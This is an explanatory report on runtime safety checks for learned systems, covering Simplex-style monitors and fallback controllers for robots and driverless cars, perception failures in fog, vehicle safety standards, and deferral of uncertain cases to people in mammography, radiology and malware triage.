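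The monitor ran well within the 50 milliseconds the real robot allowed between commands. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. That worst case is an observed maximum, not a proven one, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis. The robot also had an Intel Core i7 processor, which is more powerful than the chips in many small machines.

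The researchers did most of the computation in advance. Calculating the recoverable states for one version of a fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they compared 24 versions. The calculation included only the robot's distance from the path and its heading, for a range of path curvatures. Driving a car among pedestrians involves many more quantities, and the researchers leave such larger problems to future work.

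### Are fallback controllers too cautious?

A common objection to fallback controllers is that they waste much of what the learned controller can do. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) write in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that replacing an AI system with a traditional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of system but limits the AI's capabilities. Excessive caution can also make a system less safe if people respond by turning off the protection.

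The US Air Force faced this problem with Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 fighter jet when the jet is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out, pulling his jet out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. But Hobbs and colleagues report that, during its development, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They studied when pilots would pull up, and aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying.

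Engineers can reduce interference by finding more of the states from which a machine can recover. They usually can't calculate the full set, so they use a smaller one that they can prove is safe. If it is much smaller, the monitor will often switch to the fallback controller unnecessarily. Yang, Islam and colleagues find a provably safe set in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, using mathematical functions that prove the fallback controller will not cross a safety boundary.

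Engineers can enlarge the set by simulating the fallback controller while the machine is running. They first identify a small set of states that are clearly safe, such as a car standing still on the hard shoulder. The monitor then accepts an action if, in simulation, the fallback controller could still bring the car to one of those states without an accident. Engineers don't have to map every recoverable state in advance, but the monitor has to run a simulation at every step. Longer simulations make more states usable, but they take more computation and become more sensitive to errors in the equations.

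Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and use fallback controllers that nobody has verified. The fallback proposes a complete plan, and the monitor checks it before use. For example, a car might store a checked plan to brake and pull over, then replace it each time the monitor approves a newer one. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the car follows the stored plan. The method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The fallback can be much more capable than a simple braking program, but the monitor has to check a whole plan within each control cycle, and inaccurate equations would make the check unreliable.

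A monitor can also take current conditions into account. Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate set of recoverable states for each range of path curvature. As the robot moved, the monitor estimated how sharply the path ahead could bend and accepted only states that were recoverable for every bend in that range. A car could similarly use the 26.25-metre stopping distance when the road was certain to be dry and the 45-metre one otherwise. However, a wrong estimate can make the monitor switch too late. The robot estimated curvature from nearby points on the path. Using many points smoothed out noise but could miss a sharp bend, while using few caused false alarms.

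Several fallback controllers help because one may succeed where another would fail. At 15 m/s, a car 20 metres from an obstacle can't stop in time, but it may be able to steer into an empty lane. However, engineers have to verify each extra fallback controller and the switches between them. In Jäger and colleagues' first simulations, having both a slow and a fast fallback controller let the robot stray 0.44 metres from its path on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow one alone and 0.39 for the fast one alone. On the real robot with a look-ahead of half a second, each fallback controller stayed within the limit when used alone. All three violations at that setting occurred when both were available, and the researchers traced them to the monitor switching directly to the fast one.

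## What if the safety check misreads the world too?

In the braking example, the monitor needs the distance to the lorry. A driverless car usually gets that distance from *perception*, the software that turns data from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects. Much of that software is learned. If fog makes the perception network miss the lorry, the planner will keep the car at the same speed, and a monitor that uses the same list will allow it. The proof that the car can always stop assumes a correct distance, so it no longer applies.

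Adding a second detector helps, but often less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the main detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the second misses 1 in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss about 1 obstacle in 100,000. But suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, where the main detector misses 5% and the second misses half. Then both miss about 1 obstacle in 4,000 (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5), which is 25 times as often, even with the same overall error rates. The second detector is most useful if it works in conditions where the main one fails.

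### A detector simple enough to analyse

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called *Perception Simplex*. This runs a learned driving system beside a separate safety layer, which groups lidar points into objects with a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is simple enough that its designers could work out which obstacles it is certain to detect. For an obstacle of height y at distance x, the condition is

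y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles have to be taller, because the laser beams spread apart.

If k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres (invented values), the detector is certain to find an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at up to about 19 m/s (69 km/h) can stop within that distance. If the car must also stop for obstacles 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed detection range falls to 20 metres and the highest safe speed to about 13 m/s (46 km/h).

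The learned system plans the route and drives. If it misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. The safety layer only has to detect the obstacle, not identify it.

The guarantee covers only missed obstacles. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Fog can scatter laser light, so values of k and b measured in clear air may be wrong in fog. Because a sheet of water has no height, this detector would probably not have stopped the Waymo that drove into a flood.

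### Letting the safety layer use learned lane lines

Perception Simplex treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path, so a vehicle parked in the next lane can make the car stop. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by giving the safety layer the lane lines that the learned system detects. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and it ignores obstacles beyond the adjacent lanes.

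When the safety layer rejects an action, it can also send the obstacle's position back to the planner and request another action. It then brakes only if the new action fails the check too.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane-line version in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each entry in the table. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned system's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

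| | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane lines only | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The lane lines clearly reduced unnecessary stops. Neither protected car finished the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped. They tested replanning separately, in a simulator whose planner could accept new constraints, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They haven't yet tested both links in one driving system.

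All the runs in the table were in daylight and clear weather, with no traffic. They tested how the safety layer responds to a missed obstacle, but not whether it would keep working in the conditions that make a learned system miss one. Ten runs without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof.

### When lane lines and obstacles both go wrong

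The proof for Synergistic Simplex covers a missed obstacle only if the lane lines are correct. Bansal and colleagues argue, correctly, that wrong lane lines would endanger any car, since it could drift into oncoming traffic. But a car with Perception Simplex would still brake for an obstacle ahead, while one with Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle, because a misplaced lane line could make the obstacle appear to be in the next lane.

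Their own formulas show the cost. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that an unchecked obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is:

| Design | Probability of failure | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
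| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

With these illustrative numbers the extra risk is large, although the researchers describe it as marginal. Whether the design is worth that risk therefore depends on how rarely the two faults occur together.

The researchers allow the safety layer to use lane lines because lane detection and obstacle detection are "independent", meaning neither uses the other's output. They forbid it to use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, such as an image-cleaning step, because one fault could then affect both detectors. But in the experiments, a single network detected both lane lines and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar. Fog or an unfamiliar road could therefore spoil both outputs, even though neither depends on the other in the researchers' diagram.

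### When can engineers replace the learned part?

Engineers would like to retrain or replace a learned planner without repeating the whole safety argument. The Simplex proof allows this if the state is known and the monitor checks one proposed action at a time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out what engineers need when the state is uncertain and the planner can try again. The September 2026 draft contains proofs but no experiments, and it calls the check a *gate*.

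A common kind of gate runs a statistical test on each proposed action. Suppose every action the planner could propose is unsafe, and the test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the planner proposes k actions and the test's errors are unrelated, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a safety check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% for ten unsafe proposals and 92% for 50. This can happen without a hostile planner, because many planners generate several candidate paths or try again after a rejection. If the check makes the same error on every proposal, retrying adds no risk. If its errors never overlap, the risk is 5% times the number of proposals, up to 100%. Engineers who know only the 5% figure therefore can't tell how often the whole system will accept an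 unsafe action.

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the gate work out the whole set of permitted actions, and that engineers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. It then doesn't matter how many actions the planner proposes or how it chooses them. The researchers prove that limiting this probability is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every possible planner, including a hostile one.

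The safety argument can rest on the gate alone if, in addition, the planner has no other way to control the car and engineers have a certified fallback. The probability of breaking the safety requirement during a trip is then at most

Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the gate treats as possible, εₜ is the probability that the gate miscalculates the permitted set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback's design. A fixed calculation that always respects the range makes every εₜ zero, leaving only Γ and η.

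For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 26.25 metres to stop, and its sensors measure a stationary lorry 30 metres away. If the error is at most 2 metres, the lorry is at least 28 metres away, so the car can hold its speed until the next check a tenth of a second later and still have at least 26.5 metres. If the error could be 3 metres, the car might have only 25.5 metres at the next check, so the gate has to start braking now. In this design, more accurate sensors let the gate intervene less often, while the limit on risk stays the same.

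The difficulty with learned perception is in Γ. A network calibrated in clear weather might give the right range on 99.9% of clear trips but on a much smaller share of foggy trips, which would make the limit on risk wrong too. Wan and colleagues also warn that calibrating on trips with one planner doesn't by itself show that the range holds for other planners. If the gate uses the planner's own network to estimate the lorry's distance, replacing that network also changes the gate, so engineers have to repeat at least part of the safety argument.

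A gate can safely use the planner's suggestions to narrow the permitted set, but using them to widen it requires further proof. Wan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, so a planner that was wrong but reported high confidence could take any action. The lane lines in Synergistic Simplex also widen the set, because they let a car continue past obstacles that would otherwise make it stop. An engineer who replaces the learned network should therefore retest lane detection.

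### Situations the sensors can't tell apart

No gate can fully make up for poor sensors. Suppose a car in fog is approaching a lane that is either empty or blocked by a stopped vehicle, and the sensor readings look similar in both cases. Let α be the gate's allowed probability of permitting an unsafe action when the lane is blocked, and β its probability of refusing to let the car drive on when the lane is empty. Wan and colleagues prove that

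α + β + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how different the possible readings are in the two situations. It is 0 if the sensors can't distinguish them at all and 1 if they always can. The proof is short. The gate has only the readings to go on, so its probability of letting the car continue can differ between the two situations by at most δ.

If δ is 0.3 and engineers allow a 1% risk that the gate lets the car drive on when the lane is blocked, β must be at least 0.69, so the gate will stop the car in at least 69% of cases where the lane is empty. A better algorithm using the same readings can't lower this bound, but a sensor that works better in fog could.

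The car can still operate safely by choosing an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing down early, or by switching to the fallback. Engineers can also prevent the dangerous situation by keeping the car off the road in fog, if they can enforce that rule.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A gate can also measure everything correctly but check for too few problems. In June 2026, Tsai and Hariri found that a collision monitor missed both skipped checkpoints and wasted fuel. Running out of fuel may only inconvenience a taxi passenger, but it could kill a patient in an ambulance.

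Most of the tests used a planner with written rules, but a small one used a learned controller, with 36 simulated drives for each design. The controller completed 28% of its missions alone and 25% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible, it completed 75%.

The main tests also show the limits of better monitoring. With the mission monitor, 30 of the 108 drives still failed. The fallback had taken over at some point in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of driving safety. The mission fault was detected late or not at all in only nine. The fallback mostly slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which often wasn't enough in dense traffic.

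Looking further ahead helped at first. When the monitor looked one step ahead, the car completed 52% of missions and the fallback intervened about 17 times per drive. With four steps, the car completed 72% and the fallback intervened about five times per drive. But the four-step monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in drives without any planted fault.

### How independent are Waymo's and NVIDIA's checks?

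Waymo and the chipmaker NVIDIA both describe a separate check on a learned driving system. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, while NVIDIA describes the software it launched in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as Level 2 driver assistance, which means a human driver has to supervise it.

| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Main driving system | A large learned model with separate parts for fast perception and slower reasoning | An end-to-end learned model |
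| Check | An AI-based layer that examines every planned path | A "classical" safety stack that runs in parallel |
| What the check applies | Physical limits and traffic laws | Rule-based guardrails and a fallback plan |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the company's validation layer as an "independent" hard backstop that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the model that plans the car's path also produces signals for checking that path. The layer may therefore be a separate program that still relies on the same perception of the road.

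A separate safety layer can reject a path that the model plans through a pedestrian it has detected. But if the model never detects her, the layer can help only if it has another source of information. Neither document says whether the layer has its own obstacle detector. The layer uses AI, so engineers can't analyse it as easily as a braking formula, but it may recognise problems that a simple lidar detector would miss, such as an illegal turn.

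*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) makes the broader claim that NVIDIA's parallel stack provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's diagram (2025) shows a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning beside the end-to-end model. Safety guardrails then send either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the car's controls. If the two stacks do detect obstacles separately, the modular stack could detect a pedestrian whom the end-to-end model missed.

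But a "classical" stack may still use machine learning. NVIDIA calls the stack's perception "safety-certified" but doesn't say how it works. Its guardrail software also includes what NVIDIA calls "world model perception". Two detectors that use the same cameras or were trained on similar footage could both fail in fog. Something also has to decide which plan to use. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the system. If that evaluator relies on the end-to-end model's perception, it could approve the wrong plan.

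NVIDIA also feeds its driving model's written reasoning into its safety validation. This may help engineers find faults, but the reasoning isn't an independent check because the model under test writes it.

The companies could settle much of this by adding fog or glare to recordings with known obstacles and counting how often the driving system and the check both miss the same obstacle. If each misses 10% of obstacles in fog and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same obstacle about 1% of the time. If that rate is close to 10%, the check adds little protection in fog. None of these documents gives such a figure.

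### The case for learning the whole task

Some developers prefer a single network that learns the whole driving task, from sensor data to commands. Alex Kendall, head of the British company Wayve, says the traditional approach split driving into components and largely engineered them by hand. Wayve argues that one network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that modular software was easier to debug but that writing human values into it was very difficult.

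A hand-designed module might record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. A planner that receives only position and speed can't use that clue, but an end-to-end network can learn to. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs.

But Dolgov also calls a single network "wildly inadequate" for reaching full autonomy safely and at scale. Part of the objection is about testing. As Understanding AI explains, Waymo's engineers know what each module is supposed to do, so they can test it separately, for instance by checking whether it detected every object in a scene. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, says pure end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that strict standards would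 also favour Waymo, which has the most driverless experience.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Waymo trains its modules together, end to end, and Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". A company can also let one network drive and put a separate check after it, as NVIDIA does. The argument for end-to-end learning is that it helps a car drive well, which a check doesn't have to do. But the check needs enough detail about the scene to avoid stopping the car constantly, as Perception Simplex did when the obstacle was in the next lane.

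### What the vehicle standards ask for

Three international documents cover different reasons a car might fail to stop for a lorry. *ISO 26262* applies if a loose cable cuts off the lidar. *ISO 21448* applies if every part works as specified but the system can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. *ISO/PAS 8800*, a specification published in 2024, applies if the training data contained too few lorries in fog.

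ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Manufacturers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Manufacturers can split a requirement between two components if they show that the components are sufficiently independent, which includes checking for any single cause that could disable both. A company might therefore assign the strict requirement to a simple safety layer and hold the learned driver to a lower level.

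Bansal and colleagues interpret certification standards as prohibiting a safety layer from using learned outputs that nobody can verify. However, ISO 26262 was not written with machine learning in mind, and in practice the difficulty is producing the evidence it requires for a neural network.

ISO 21448 requires makers to reduce the risk from conditions known to trigger such failures, search for others, and justify accepting the risk that remains. It is the closest of the three to the problem of distribution shift. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Makers should set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit them, assemble the evidence into an argument, and keep monitoring the component after release.

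Certification under one of these documents is weak evidence of compliance with the others. Kani reports that NVIDIA's DriveOS operating system meets the requirements for level D of ISO 26262. That is evidence that the software beneath the driving model handles faults predictably, but not that the model will recognise a lorry in fog.

### Can a car recognise the edge of its domain?

An operational design domain reduces how often a car meets conditions it can't handle. Suppose 2% of trips would run into dense fog, and the maker excludes fog from the domain. If weather reports and sensors identify the fog in time on 90% of those trips, only 0.2% of all trips enter the fog.

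That is a tenfold reduction, but on the remaining trips the car behaves as if the air were clear. Its monitor may allow a speed that is safe only if the car can detect obstacles as far away as it would in clear air. These trips are also likely to involve fog that is hard to recognise, such as a patch just beyond a bend. If the safety proof assumes clear air, it doesn't cover these trips, however rare they are.

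A car can easily enforce some limits, such as using a map to stay off freeways or a clock to avoid driving at night. Limits on driving in fog, flooding or unplanned roadworks are harder to enforce because the car often has to detect these conditions itself, using sensors and software that they may already have impaired. Regulators found this problem in Tesla's program for detecting poor visibility, which sometimes gave no warning until just before a crash.

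Engineers therefore have to test both how early a car recognises the boundary and how it behaves inside it. They could drive a car into gradually thickening fog on a test track and record its speed and detection range. At 19 m/s, the car in the lidar example needs 40 metres to stop. If the fog cuts the detection range to 20 metres, the car must have slowed to 13 m/s by then. Braking at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, it would need about 1.5 seconds' warning to slow down that much.

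## When should a model hand a case to a person or a fixed rule?

A self-driving car can slow down when it detects that it is reaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Software that reads mammograms or ranks suspicious files only gives advice, so it has no equivalent action. Its designers can still have it withhold an uncertain answer and let a person or a fixed rule decide the case.

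### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a model declines to answer the cases on which it is least certain. The simplest version takes the model's highest class probability as its confidence, g(x), and answers only if

g(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold the developer chooses. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, P(g(x) ≥ τ). *Selective risk* is its error rate on those cases, P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) ≥ τ), where f(x) is the model's answer. Raising τ lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk, provided the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

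Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a hospital defers the 200 least certain cases to doctors. If 60 of the errors are among those 200, the model gets 40 of the other 800 wrong, so its selective risk (the error rate on the cases it answers) is 5%. Then a new scanner doubles the model's errors to 200. The hospital still defers the 200 least certain cases, but only 50 of the errors are among them. The model now gets 150 of the other 800 wrong, and its selective risk rises to 18.75%.

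Doctors make mistakes too, especially on hard cases. The table assumes that they get 20% of the deferred cases wrong.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers everything | 100 | 200 |
| Model's errors on the 800 cases it answers | 40 | 150 |
| Doctors' errors on the 200 deferred cases | 40 | 40 |
| Total errors with deferral | 80 | 190 |

Deferral prevents 20 errors before the shift and only 10 after it. Deferring 200 cases at random after the shift would have caught about 40 of the 200 errors, so the confidence score has become little better than chance at identifying errors. Coverage is 80% both before and after the shift, so a hospital that tracked only how often the model deferred would see no change.

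Deferring a small share of cases can prevent many errors in familiar conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports that withholding 1.8% of a model's predictions removed 35% of its errors and cut selective risk from 3.40% to 2.24%. This result comes from one pair of thresholds on one public image dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that, on images of the digestive tract split at random, a model made no errors on the quarter of cases where it was most confident. Under a shift in image resolution, it got 15% of its most confident quarter wrong and missed 39% of the abnormal images in it. The researchers conclude that deferral reliably picks out normal cases, but their figures imply that about 18% of the images the model confidently called normal were abnormal, which is far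 too many to leave without human review.

A system can also decide when to abstain by checking whether the inputs have changed, without relying on the model's confidence. Shakhovska and colleagues report that such a monitor, computed from unlabelled inputs, cut error by 28%. How good that reduction is depends on how many cases the monitor turned away. In the hospital example, before the shift, deferring a fifth of the cases halved the error rate.

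### Learning who is better at which cases

Selective prediction considers only how likely the model is to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong. A second program, the *rejector*, passes on case x when

P(model wrong | x) > P(person wrong | x) + c

where c is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. Take c as 0.02. If the model has a 25% chance of missing a faint fracture and the doctor on call has a 35% chance, the model should keep the case. If the model has an 8% chance of error on a pneumonia case and the doctor has 3%, the doctor should take it. A rule that deferred whenever confidence fell below 80% would make the opposite choice both times.

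Most research on learning to defer simulates the human. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings into one composite reader. They also gave the rejector a third option, which was to defer the case and show the reader the AI's findings.

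| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with AI help on every case | 92.3% |
| Rejector choosing between AI and radiologists | 92.0% |
| Rejector with the third option | 97.5% |

The best version deferred 38% of cases. Its five-point gain is surprising because the rejector did equally well when its only input was the name of the condition, so it can't have been picking out difficult images. It amounted to a fixed table with one row for each of 14 conditions. Such a table helps if the AI is better at some conditions and radiologists at others, but then the version that chose only between the AI and radiologists should also have helped, and it didn't. Sun and colleagues suggest that this version overfitted a small dataset, but that explanation seems incomplete because the choice needs only 14 rows.

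All the X-rays came from one dataset, so the study did not test performance at a new hospital. The three-way version also did best on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated the AI and the AI-assisted readers in those tests.

A rejector relies on estimates of the model's error rate and the person's, and both can go out of date. For example, the model's error rate changes when a hospital replaces its scanner, as does the human error rate when a new team of doctors takes over. Even one doctor's error rate varies over a work shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a method meant to account for this.

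### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening has produced much larger studies. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation by Dutch researchers on 41,469 past exams from Utrecht. The AI model decided alone when it was certain, whether the answer was "normal" or "recall for more tests". Two radiologists read the rest. The researchers measured uncertainty by the *entropy* of p, the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region:

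H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. A region where p is 2% has an entropy of 0.14. The researchers set the thresholds on half the women and tested the strategy on the other half.

| | Two radiologists | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exams radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

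The AI would have confidently dismissed one cancer found at screening, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue). It would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman on its own.

The saving in radiologists' time may be smaller than 38%, because the deferred exams were harder. The AI's AUC was 0.87 on them and 0.96 on the exams it kept, and younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. The study also didn't test the AI at a new site. After a change of scanner, the network might give a visible cancer a probability of 2%. Because of the low entropy, the exam would then not be sent to radiologists, who could have found the cancer.

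A randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden tested a more cautious design, in which the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each exam. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Earlier results showed that AI support cut reading work by 44% (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*).

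The main safety measure was *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out an increase of more than 20% but doesn't establish a reduction. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of choosing the number of readers.

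Some studies have tested deferral at new sites. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades liver scarring and passes some scans to a radiologist. The system reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%, and its score on a measure similar to the AUC was 0.92 on familiar data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. Even so, thresholds may need adjusting at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the system's threshold. A deferral threshold depends on the same model scores, so a hospital should expect to reset it too.

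### Fixed rules for handing over

A deferral rule doesn't have to use the model's confidence. In the worked example, the hospital could defer every image from a type of scanner that wasn't in the training data. All images from the new scanner would then go to doctors until the hospital had tested the model on them. This would give doctors much more work, but it would catch a change that the confidence score mostly missed. It would not catch changes that the rule didn't cover, such as nurses entering vital signs an hour late.

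A simple rule sometimes works as well as a confidence score for deciding which cases to defer. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested tumour-outlining models on scans from an external dataset. One model's outlines had an average overlap with the true ones of 0.366, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deferring only the 22 scans on which it outlined nothing raised the average for the rest to 0.450. Deferring the scans with the lowest confidence did no better until more than about 20% were deferred. At 30%, the average was 0.516, and complete failures had fallen from 28.8% to 7.2%.

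Half of the scans deferred at that level had tumours of 1.9 millilitres or less, so the radiologist would get the tumours that are hardest to see. The rule about empty outlines would also be less efficient in a clinic where many patients have no tumour, because an empty outline would usually be correct there.

### Which files should an analyst open first?

Security teams receive more suspicious files than they can examine, so they need a ranking as well as a verdict on each file. Alharbi and Syed propose a ranking system for Windows programs but have published only a design and a test plan. Their main dataset contains 45,000 files per week. A detector gives each file a calibrated probability of being malicious, and that probability alone determines the file's place in the queue. The analyst also sees the features that contributed most, a check of those features against known malware behaviours,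 and a drift flag if the detector's score fits poorly with its scores on earlier files.

The drift flag doesn't change a file's rank, which could be a serious weakness. Suppose a team can open 450 files a week. A program from a new family might get a drift flag but only a 5% probability of being malicious, and be 20,000th in the queue, so nobody would open it. The team could avoid this by reserving perhaps 50 of its 450 weekly files for a random sample of flagged files with low scores.

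For the behaviour check, the researchers translate a file's most influential features into a set of techniques, such as "starts with the computer". They compare it with a reference set from capa, an open-source tool that looks for a program's capabilities using fixed rules. If M is the first set and R the second, the consistency score is

C = 2|M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

With three techniques in M, four in R and two in both, C is 4/7, or 0.57. The researchers plan to compare the real scores with scores from a scrambled translation to see how much agreement arises by chance.

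It is unknown what the fixed rules catch. Alharbi and Syed will use the capa results that came with the dataset instead of running capa themselves, and will treat those results as noisy without assessing their quality. The score also leaves out files for which either set is empty. This could exclude many programs that hide their code, because both the features and capa's results come from examining the file without running it.

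No analysts have tested the system. If the researchers get ethics approval, they plan to hold an expert review. Otherwise, they would check the output against a list of requirements. They also plan to measure whether the consistency score is lower when the detector is wrong about a highly ranked file. If it is, a low score would give an analyst a reason to examine the file more closely.

### The person as a fallback

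A person needs time to take over. A driver may have only a few seconds. A radiologist can read deferred exams later in the day, but may not have time to read them all. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study) puts the average mammogram reading at 59 seconds. At that rate, one reader needs about 3.3 hours for 200 deferred exams. If a new scanner makes the model uncertain about 600 exams, the reader needs almost ten hours.

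The overload is worst when the deferral rule works as intended, because a shift causes the model to defer many cases at once. Waymo had a similar problem when the San Francisco blackout stranded many of its cars. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what to do when the queue of deferred cases gets too long. Lowering the confidence threshold would clear the queue, but the hospital would then be accepting answers the model is unsure of just after conditions have changed.

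Reviewers' attention is another limit. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study in Germany, found that radiologists spent less time on exams the AI had tagged as normal. That is sensible if the tags are right, but any cancer the AI has missed also gets less scrutiny. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a doctor who checks 50 a day will see about one error a month and have little chance to learn what its errors look like.

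People can also trust a model too much, as the trial with deliberately biased predictions showed, but they don't always. In the GEMINI study, the AI flagged 1,345 exams for an additional review by senior readers, who recalled only 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. They read about 90% of the flagged exams at least as fast as a routine one. When rejecting false alarms, these readers had a specific finding to examine, whereas a reader who doubts a "normal" result has to search the whole image for something the AI didn't mark.

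Lack of practice is harder to measure. If the model handles all the routine cases, doctors in training see fewer of them, and the remaining cases teach them little about what normal looks like. A driver who seldom drives also lacks practice, and has to take over in the worst conditions.

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice and monitor the model by having them read a random 5% of the cases the model answers, without seeing its answer. In the worked example, that is 40 extra cases. If the doctors' readings are accurate, they should disagree with the model on about two of these before the shift and seven or eight after it. Over several batches, this would reveal a rise in errors that the deferral rate did not show.

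### What to tell the person who takes over

There is little direct evidence about which explanations help people decide whether to take over. The clinician trials mostly measured the final diagnosis, and heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The reader of a heat map must also work out whether anything is wrong.

The GEMINI study suggests that it helps readers to know what information the model lacked. Its readers dismissed over half of the extra reviews after looking at each woman's previous mammograms, which the AI couldn't take into account. A note saying "previous images not considered" would direct a reader to evidence that could settle the case. The study didn't test such a note, so this is an inference from how the readers worked.

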